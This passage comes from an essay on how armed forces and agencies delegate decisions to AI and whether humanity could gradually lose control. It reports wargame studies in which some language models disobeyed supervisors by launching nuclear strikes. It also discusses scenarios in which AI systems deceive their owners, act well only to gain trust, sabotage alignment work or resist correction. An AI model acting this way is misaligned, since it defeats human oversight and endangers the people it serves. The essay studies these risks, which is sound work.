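| Target detection | What the sensors have found | Software labels a shape in a satellite image as a rocket launcher |
| Target selection | Which of the things found to attack, and in what order | Software puts the launcher at the top of a strike list |
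| Engagement | Whether to carry out the attack | A drone hits the launcher without waiting for approval |
| Strategy or escalation | Whether to start, widen or end a war | A system orders strikes on the country that supplied the launcher |

Armed forces already commonly use AI to detect targets. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their project in the field, and that three didn't know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment. This may be partly because some of the projects were at an early stage. Delegating detection gives up little control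 if a person checks the target before anyone shoots. But if the software labels a school bus as a troop carrier, everyone who handles the case afterwards starts from that label.

The US military used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, relaying The Washington Post. A single reviewer working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each target, while fifty reviewers working eight hours apiece could have spent 24 minutes on each. Glavcom doesn't give the number of reviewers or the time they took. "Identify" could mean that Claude found the targets, recommended striking them, or both.

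Reviewers may not use the time they have. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, by a Financial Times columnist in The Straits Times, describes AI cutting the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. People also tend to trust machines after being warned not to. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 percent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. An officer reviewing a queue of recommended strikes could easily trust the system in the same way.

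That officer would still take the blame. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the Pentagon's position that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. An operator can bear full legal responsibility for a strike while having little more than nominal control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

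Israel's wars in Gaza and Lebanon raised the same worry earlier. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that American technology companies helped Israel track targets there while civilian deaths soared. This led people to fear that the tools had contributed to those deaths, but deaths could have risen for other reasons, such as looser rules about whom to strike.

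Evidence on engagement is harder to interpret. Glavcom reports that both sides in Ukraine increasingly rely on autonomous strike systems. That could mean drones that steer themselves toward a tank a soldier has chosen, or drones that find and choose the tank themselves. Only the second kind makes the decision to attack. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Its April doctrine nevertheless describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates actions in current systems. A person monitoring the AI has to notice a bad attack and stop it in time, which is harder than declining to start one.

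The United States is also setting up an organization for such weapons. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered planning for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). A December 3 memo set milestones for establishing it by the following October, though Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes its support in Congress as doubtful.

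As far as outsiders know, no government has let an AI system decide whether to go to war or use nuclear weapons. But AI could still influence these decisions through the advice leaders receive. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's plan to connect its command systems relies on AI to organize and analyse incoming information, and that one of the plan's priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A system that filtered warnings and drafted possible responses would have the kind of agenda control that X had over the town committee's budget.

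Simulations give commanders reason for caution. When researchers had five language models play national decision-makers, all five escalated conflicts early, and most of them sometimes chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of twelve models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Both studies used older models in games, and a system built and tested for a military headquarters might behave very differently. But better reasoning did not remove the problem in the later study, so commanders shouldn't assume newer models are free of it.

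### What states have put in writing

The main American limit on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching off its functions.

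None of this requires a person to approve each strike. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the directive's 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version kept the phrase about appropriate levels of judgment. Yet in the statement that NOTUS quotes, the Pentagon cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop.

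The exemptions are widest where speed matters most. An autonomous weapon needs no senior review if it defends a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, an operator supervises it, and it fires only at equipment. The directive does not cover cyber weapons. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, objects that it also leaves out the operations of the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

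Outsiders can't easily tell how the review works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials confirmed the process had begun but would not discuss particular weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists an enacted provision on notification of waivers of the directive's requirements, which implies that officials can waive them.

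The directive may soon change. President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report on that month's UN talks, describes the revision as still under way. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would ensure people keep authority over lethal force. A law would be harder to loosen than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

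CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the rules cover only the drone that delivers the explosive, better enforcement wouldn't stop an army from delegating every judgment that leads to a strike and keeping a person only to pull the trigger.

A draft UN text negotiated in Geneva in September 2026 would have required a person to verify targets that AI had identified. Glavcom reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on the last day removing provisions, including this one. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* adds that requirements for such weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably" were also removed. The two military rivals were able to cooperate, but they did so to keep their own options open.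 If both armies prefer that each be free to delegate decisions to AI, they resemble the insurers who both profited from dropping review and left other people worse off.

At the November conference, states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that a month earlier 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

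The United States and China went further on nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, notes that both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement covers the decision to launch, but not the systems that detect an attack and advise a president on how to respond. Neither side can check that the other is complying.

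Trump and Xi reached a broader but less well documented understanding in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese state news agency's account, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions specifically.

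Even taken literally, Bessent's version of the understanding would leave most military delegation alone. Nobody has defined a "major" action, but a drone choosing which tank to attack would hardly count as one. Bessent also spoke of people being "involved" in decisions that AI makes, and someone who signs a list without reading it would meet that description. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Still, the understanding suggests that both leaders see some value in appearing to keep people in charge, and negotiators could build on that.

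### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply the AI can also set limits. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account of the dispute that followed. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

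The Pentagon wouldn't accept those two. On February 27, 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

The courts reached opposite results because the laws define the risk differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that one law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside the designation under that law, finding that the law didn't cover a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. According to The Vanguard USA, the judge also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

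The other law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one, holding that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but the judges thought the law applied to what Anthropic did, whatever its reasons.

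Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling would allow a law aimed at hostile foreigners to be used against any government contractor. On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The ruling stands unless the full court takes the case and overturns it.

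Here the government penalized a supplier for trying to keep a decision in human hands, which is the opposite of fining a company for dropping human review. Anthropic puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, and other suppliers have presumably noticed. Trump's June memorandum made this a general policy. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its principles, one of which is that no company may be able to disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's approval. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses the memorandum, which many people regard as a response to this dispute.

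The government's argument is serious, because a supplier that can switch off an army's software has power over that army without any voter having granted it. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to effective control. Commanders lack that ability if a company can change the system without telling them. Anthropic and the Pentagon could each claim to be defending human control, because their disagreement was about which people should have it. But if suppliers may not set limits, only the government's own limits remain, and it can loosen them whenever it feels that it is falling behind.

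Anthropic's restrictions were also narrower than the dispute might suggest. They applied to autonomous attacks but did not stop the military from using Claude to identify targets in Iran. Bloomberg reports that the company wanted people to make the final decision to use force and considered the technology not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The objection about reliability will weaken as the technology improves.

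### Automating administration

Civil agencies are under pressure to delegate even without rivals. A benefits office usually has a backlog and a fixed budget, and software that settles a claim in seconds helps with both. A policyholder who dislikes an insurer's automated decisions can switch to another company, but someone refused a state benefit can only appeal. The agency therefore saves money while other people suffer much of the harm from its mistakes, and this will continue until a court or a minister objects.

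Competitive pressure can still come from the public's own use of AI. If taxpayers' AI agents write thousands of objections, a tax office whose staff read every one will soon be years behind. The office could then charge for objections, limit their number, or have an AI system answer them. The last option is likely to annoy the fewest people at first.

The US Department of Homeland Security, which runs border control and immigration enforcement, has kept limits on its use of AI but made them easier to set aside. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's revised AI policy still prohibits staff from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or the denial of benefits. However, the chief AI officer may now waive any of the policy's requirements, including its prohibitions, after consulting other officials and documenting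 the reasons. A waiver can't override the law or governmentwide policy.

The revision also changed when the department must have people oversee an AI system. The previous version required oversight for AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The new one requires it for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. How often oversight is required will depend largely on how officials interpret "principal". For example, an officer who reads a risk score, glances at the file and refuses the application could describe the score as one factor among several.

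The word "solely" has a similar weakness. An agency satisfies the ban if a person takes some part in each decision, even if that person always agrees with the software. None of this shows that the department has automated arrests or refusals, and the policy could work well if officials grant few waivers and reviewers examine each decision carefully. But the policy lets the department delegate much more without asking Congress.

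### Commanders who want to keep control

Armed forces seem to have more reason than other organizations to keep control of decisions. Commanders depend on having their orders followed, and a weapon that attacks the wrong people can kill their own troops or start a fight they didn't want. An army also suffers much of the harm from its own mistakes, which gives it a reason to keep human review. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. According to ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Vice President J.D. Vance has also spoken of the need for safeguards on autonomous weapons. Even the April doctrine contains a warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight.

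This caution has had little effect on target detection, where it wasn't needed because people can still catch a false detection later. It offers less protection for target selection, because a commander who would never agree to hand over the choice of targets can still lose control of it by approving more recommendations than anyone could check.

Commanders have already accepted autonomous engagement where people are too slow, as the directive's exemption for defending ships and bases shows. Elsewhere they are reluctant largely because they doubt its reliability. Bradley could foresee AI determining which targets to hit, once people were confident that it would deliver violence only where they intended. People may gain that confidence fairly soon. But a commander who allows autonomous engagement needn't lose much effective control if they decide what the weapon may attack, confine it to a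 certain area and time, and can call it back. Such a commander could have more control than one who personally authorizes every strike on a list that nobody has time to check.

The argument is strongest for strategy and escalation. Nuclear powers have had computers for most of the nuclear age, and none has acknowledged letting a computer order a launch by itself. The decision is so rare that human review is almost no burden in ordinary times, and a single error could destroy the state that made it. But a president with a few minutes to respond to a reported attack depends heavily on whatever produced the report. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

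Rulers who value control also have a reason to delegate, because obedient machines, as in AI-Dystopia, would free them from relying on subordinates who might refuse an order. This would concentrate power, and a ruler's wish to stay in charge would not prevent it.

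## Whether the drift becomes permanent and reaches everyone

The fourth premise of the reply to muddling through is that the loss of effective control eventually becomes permanent and extends to everyone, including rulers and shareholders. A ruler with obedient machines is still a person in control, so humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Widespread delegation alone doesn't establish the premise, because people might take the decisions back later, or a few people might never give them up.

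### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest argument for the premise, in six claims. (1) Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this. (2) People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. (3) As the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken. (4) Where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did. (5) Trouble in one system spreads to the others, because money can buy political influence and political influence can make money. (6) If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not be able to feed themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

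The argument rests mainly on the idea that institutions have served people because they needed them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share has stayed around 60 percent for over a century. A shop sells people coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. Governments have also needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic rule and became democracies after two generations. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and they can refuse orders.

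Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. But a belief that AI systems spread among themselves could survive the ruin of its human believers.

This history fits the argument but also shows its limits. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved and gave them no say. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, it generally lost. The economy needed those Americans' work throughout that period. Being needed seems to have protected people from mass starvation more reliably than it gave them control, so they would lose more protection than control if AI made them unnecessary.

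### What would make decisions hard to take back

The best-documented obstacle is the loss of skill. A whole profession loses its skills more slowly than a pilot who relies on the autopilot, but the loss is harder to reverse. Suppose a profession's members are spread evenly across a forty-year career. If it stopped training newcomers today, half its members would retire within twenty years and the rest within forty. Manuals would survive, and AI tutors might teach from them, so people could probably rebuild the profession with some effort, unless the work had by then moved beyond what any person can learn.

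Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate when the drift would become permanent. In Sahoo's model, governments spend on visible crises and lose the analysts who could plan ahead, so they delegate more. Once human capacity falls below a threshold, no institution has enough reason to pay for rebuilding it. The simulations reach that point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people can formally contest automated decisions and governments reserve some attention for high-impact problems. These dates follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured the threshold or shown that it exists.

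People may also stop learning a skill before machines can do the work. A student who expects AI to translate contracts within five years has little reason to spend those years learning to do it, and an employer has little reason to pay for the training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Expecting automation makes it more likely, because fewer people remain who can do the work instead. The reasoning is sound, but they don't measure the effect, and if employers still need some translators to check the machines, the shortage will raise translators' pay and attract students again.

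Another obstacle is that organizations come to depend on one another's systems. A shipping company can't on its own go back to having people plan its routes if ports, customs offices and insurers all expect an answer within a second. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, a single supplier's model that they could replace with another's. Taking AI out of many connected institutions at once would be much harder, though nobody has yet had to try.

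In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave two reasons people could eventually lose the ability to reverse such changes. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the system they had made so powerful could stop them. By then, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the reversal, and most of them would be machines. The first reason applies to any system that people rely on, but the second assumes that alignment has failed, because it requires machines that resist their owners.

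There is good evidence that companies use their profits to protect themselves from governments. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, so the case shows that lobbying can delay a correction for a generation, but not that it can prevent one permanently. AI companies could have far more money than cigarette makers had, and voters could have less economic power than they had then.

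Even a successful correction can create a new dependence. If machines take most jobs, a government can tax the companies that own them and pay everyone an income. People then have money to spend again, but they need the government's payments and it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people must now rely on the state to protect their interests just as it loses one of its reasons to do so.

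### Oil states

Some governments already need little from their citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from outside the domestic economy, such as from oil sales. People who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the army and leading families. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on AI revenue to become less responsive to its citizens in the same way.

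The comparison with oil monarchies understates the problem in one respect. An oil monarch still needs human soldiers and police, who might change sides. A government with automated forces would not need them, and it might also detect protests before they could grow.

The comparison with oil states fails in other respects. An oil state typically controls its oil, whereas AI profits go to companies whose owners can lobby, bargain or threaten to leave. A government that depends on five companies for its taxes has to please the people who run them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which is some reason for hope in countries that already have working elections. But oil didn't replace Norway's workers, who still pay taxes and can still strike.

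The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who defends the overall argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that taxation matters so much. He thinks governments heed people because of what people could do if ignored, such as rebel or refuse to work, and that AI would weaken those threats whether or not people still paid income tax.

The main weakness of the comparison with oil states is that oil doesn't make decisions. When citizens of an oil state lose influence, a royal family or a ruling party gains it. Rentier states are therefore evidence for power concentration, but none is an example of a country where everyone lost control.

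### Who would own the machines

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help small groups take power, accepts that most people could lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, but finds it hard to see how everyone could. He guesses that this outcome, with alignment solved and all humans disempowered, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His estimate comes from notes he called very rough, written after a couple of days on the paper.

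One of his objections is that people own the capital. Wages might disappear, but the income from machines would go to their owners, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they grew rich anyway, governments could tax their income at more than 50 percent. The state could give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that people wouldn't depend on a yearly payment.

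Beren Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, replies with the example of the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution but was a minor force within one or two centuries. Factories and railways became more valuable than farmland. Most of the growth went to new firms, which often needed little outside money and were hard for outsiders to buy into. People who held on to today's assets could likewise grow richer while owning a shrinking share of the economy.

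Someone has to own the rest of the wealth. In the Industrial Revolution it was mostly industrialists, so the aristocrats lost out to other people. For everyone to lose out, machines would have to become the new owners, or the human owners would have to lose control of what they owned. Davidson sees no competitive pressure toward machine ownership, because an owner can let an AI make as much money as possible without ever checking on it and still collect the proceeds. Some readers of Millidge's essay argued similarly that if the machines were aligned, it would be as if the aristocrats' share of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to making the aristocrats richer.

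Mowshowitz thinks that many people will nevertheless set their systems free, since an AI that can gather resources and pursue a goal without its owner's interference will pursue it better. But this shows only that owners will stop giving instructions. Kulveit has a better reply, that people can remain owners in name after losing control. The British tax authority descends from officials who collected customs for a medieval king, who had a lot of say over what they collected and could spend it. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he no longer has much influence over what it collects or how the money is spent.

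Ownership also depends on a state willing to enforce it. Unlike a worker, a person who lives entirely on investments can't earn more if they lose their savings. Davidson is right that the end of wages wouldn't by itself disempower everyone, but it would leave owners relying on the government's protection and on their AI managers' honesty. Their effective control would depend mostly on that honesty, which is a question about alignment.

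Davidson extends the point to culture: if people have the money, their tastes will decide which books, films and ideas succeed. Kulveit answers that culture shapes those tastes, and that people with almost no money already influence the very rich through anonymous social media accounts. One commenter doubts that AI could win the argument just by producing more content. If 1 percent of the content-making systems worked for groups that favoured human control, their output might still be as entertaining as the rest, and people might prefer its message, though nobody has evidence of how an audience in that position would respond.

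### Seeing it coming

A coup might be over before anyone could respond, but a process that takes years gives people time to understand it and to use powerful AI to counter it. Davidson concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. He adds that if everyone were losing everything, nearly everyone would want to stop it.

But people may lose the ability to respond long before they suffer much. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time when people die from an earlier time when they no longer have a way out. He quotes a forecast that put the loss of a way out one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty years away. Some steps can't be undone, such as publishing a powerful model that anyone can copy. The objection that people will respond once they suffer works well against absolute disempowerment, in which people go hungry and know it, but less well against relative disempowerment,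 because people who get richer every year have little reason to demand a change.

Kulveit compares the future of powerful people to the decline of kings into figureheads. A commenter pointed out that this decline was not subtle. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, his son James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was also executed. The history supports Davidson's view that powerful people notice when they are losing power, though these kings lost it anyway.

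Davidson expects leaders to have much better warning than that, because presidents and chief executives will want, and be able to get, truthful AI advisers that tell them where their decisions lead. Another critic of the paper finds it implausible that very powerful people would never ask for such advice.

They may ask and then ignore the answer. Leaders today often choose bad advisers when good ones are available. One commenter proposed a "law of conservation of wisdom": an AI that gives unwise people what they want won't make them wise, because they may want to keep their beliefs. Another of the paper's authors imagines a leader who knowingly accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI do as it pleases afterward. If enough leaders accept, they may displace those who refuse.

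Kulveit also questions whom the adviser would serve. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If an official asked how to prevent this, the adviser might tell them that the government needs massive reform, and then that it can't assist with anything that would destabilize the government. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has moved from a republic toward a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight that. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't see the first problem coming and change the systems' goals. Kulveit answers that a leader already serves the institution as much as they direct it, in return for status and a share of its power.

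Good advice would make it unlikely that every leader lost control through ignorance. A few attentive people would also be enough to prevent the disempowerment of everyone. If only 1 percent of people listened to good advice, they might keep their influence while the rest lost theirs, which would still be a terrible result.

### Making a deal

Restraining competition requires much wider participation than keeping one's own fortune does. Competition would continue if only half of the relevant decision-makers let their advisers negotiate a limit on unsupervised AI.

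Davidson thinks few people would have to agree, because only a small number of states and companies lead in AI. They deal with one another repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation if each can see what the others do. Governments can regulate the companies, and truthful AI could help them all reach an agreement. As a last resort, leaders could retreat to a bunker while their AI systems fought or competed for them, then claim whatever the systems had won.

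Mowshowitz is far more pessimistic. He argues that people who can't agree to pause the development of AI are unlikely to agree on limits on its use, which involves many more firms and individuals. He also answers the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects checks and balances to last because AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude against people. Mowshowitz replies that competition among AI systems can push people aside without collusion, and that people would have to act together to prevent this.

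Even a few parties can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all, because there is no obviously right way to divide the gains. Checking compliance could be harder still, for a reason Davidson himself describes. To confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise, an inspecting AI would have to look through that AI's training data and code. The other country would fear that the inspecting AI might pass on secrets. To rule this out, it would have to examine the inspecting AI in turn, which the first country would refuse for the same reason.

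Having few rivals therefore helps, but Davidson's conclusion also requires a way to see what they are doing. If each rival gives up little by holding back, it might continue to do so even with weak evidence about what the others are doing. One defender of the paper says that if holding back means giving up a lot, people could enter the trap knowingly.

### The price of staying in charge

The two sides mainly disagree about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep people in control. A defender of the argument imagines two teams of people and AI systems, A and B, of which only the more powerful survives the week. The people in A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in B give the same instruction but add that they must stay in charge. In this scenario, A survives because B's AI has to work under an extra condition, but A's people are no longer in control.

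The critic who received this example replied that if alignment is solved, the condition puts B at almost no disadvantage, because B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does, keep a few people safe, and ask them at the end how to use what it has won. Suppose instead that alignment isn't solved, and that B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. B stops for a month to work on alignment, which has an even chance of succeeding. B then finishes first only if it was more than a month ahead, which has a one in three chance. It therefore wins with aligned AI one time in six. Without the pause, it would win half the time.

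That is a serious loss, but B suffers it only once. If staying in charge instead reduced B's resources relative to A's by 5 percent every year, the ratio would fall to about 8 percent of its original value after fifty years. The critic expects a single delay to be enough, while defenders expect people to keep facing a choice between safety and performance.

Davidson offers an argument for the single delay. For everyone to lose control gradually, without machines seizing power, AI has to be misaligned enough to neglect people's interests but not enough to rebel. He doubts this middle state would last. Millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, would have years to work on alignment. If they started out fairly well aligned, they would align their successors better, and those successors would do the same. If they were badly aligned, they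 might sabotage the work, and humanity would face an ordinary AI takeover instead. He allows that systems might neither help with alignment nor hide their failings, but thinks people would probably notice.

The defenders reply that people may not wait for the improvement. Suppose an aligned AI tells a company that it can build a successor that will beat all rivals but has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. The company can say yes, and the AI does nothing wrong by obeying. If companies take ten such gambles in a row, the chance that all turn out well is about 35 percent. Thorough checks may remain expensive even when a system is aligned, and firms that skip them will get to market sooner. Developers may also train AI to do what customers pay for, leaving it weak at the slow, untested thinking that this problem needs.

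Davidson's two outcomes are plausible, but no one has shown that alignment research done by AI would correct itself in this way. If it did, the case for everyone losing control would be much weaker. Kulveit says the case would still hold if "aligned" means only that a system does what its developer wants and approves. Davidson disagrees, and much of the debate is about how much they expect alignment in that sense to guarantee.

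### Davidson's case for the other side

Davidson then tried to write the most convincing story he could in which everyone loses control. In it, about twenty companies develop the leading models, in rival blocs that include the United States, China and Europe, and hundreds of other firms turn them into products. The systems don't seek power, but they divert resources to pointless ends of their own. Deploying them still gives people an advantage over their neighbours, so people come to believe things that excuse it, such as that AI deserves its share or that what happens in twenty years isn't their concern. They choose assistants that flatter them, and take warnings as insults from the other side.

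A sensible minority sees the problem, but it uses less AI and starts fewer companies, so its share of the world shrinks. Leaders fail to stop the process because there are hundreds of them, they can't verify each other's promises, and none of them expects to die. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that give them less than 1 percent of the value and use the rest for purposes no human cares about. Davidson finds it harder to believe that people would let such a process kill them.

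He also tried to tell the story with alignment solved. In this version, developers could make truthful AI but don't sell it, because it embarrasses them and customers prefer flattery. The companies won't admit even to themselves that they are holding it back, so their own staff lose access to truthful AI too. The few people who still find honest systems own less than 1 percent of the world's wealth, and they lose when everyone votes on what to do with the rest.

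Davidson found both stories more convincing than he had expected, but still thought them unlikely. Large cultural changes often happen as older generations die, so they might happen more slowly if people live very long lives. AI would have to be truthful wherever someone could check it, which might make it truthful elsewhere, and a company's employees would want honest systems for their own use. A defender replied that old people lose much of their cultural influence when they stop working, well before they die, and that nearly everyone would be out of work in this future.

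The reply to muddling through is supposed to apply even to AI that does what its users want, so the version with solved alignment matters more to that reply. That version is also the weaker one, because it requires almost every developer to withhold a product that some customers would pay for, and almost everyone with power to avoid looking for it. The other version is more credible, but only because its machines are misaligned.

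### Christiano's slow failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), the best-known earlier account of a gradual loss of control, also centers on misaligned machines. It describes what Christiano expects if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of making AI try to do what its users want. His first story is about measurement. Trial and error can teach a machine to reduce the number of reported crimes, because reports are easy to count. Teaching it to prevent crime is harder, because it might learn to discourage people from reporting crimes instead.

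In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become so complicated that people need other machines, trained in the same way, to find the faults. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors in these companies try to use their returns to change the world, but advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People do get richer for a time, and experts have real disagreements about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind. Christiano doubts that everyone would ever agree, at any one moment, that things had gone wrong.

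In his second story, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as this earns them more trust, and testing for good behaviour mostly trains them to look better. Then a war or a cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail at once, and people can't recover. People could also lose control without a visible disaster. Military leaders might issue an order one day and find that nothing happens, and their attempt to respond would rely on the same machines.

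Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome but disagree about the cause. They argue that each system can do its own job as instructed while civilization as a whole moves away from what people want. This argument is more general than Christiano's, but it doesn't clearly explain how the people at the top would lose control. In Christiano's account, they keep only nominal control, because advisers deceive the owners of wealth and generals' orders are not carried out. Misalignment also makes the loss more permanent. Aligned machines would help people relearn old skills and take decisions back, even after decades of dependence, whereas Christiano's misaligned machines would resist.

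### Everyone, or everyone but a few

If alignment succeeds, the drift most likely ends with power concentrated among owners and officials. The forces that Kulveit and colleagues describe would still remove most people's wages, their ability to strike and their value as soldiers. Owners and officials would not need to plan a coup, because letting competition continue would end their dependence on everyone else.

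Kulveit objects that Davidson overestimates how much control the people at the top have even now. A chief executive who ignored profits would soon lose the job, so on this view a few dozen leaders aren't free to steer the institutions they head. This fairly describes a chief executive who answers to investors, workers and courts. But AI could free that executive from needing the workers, and perhaps from fearing the courts, and so increase the personal power of whoever holds the top positions.

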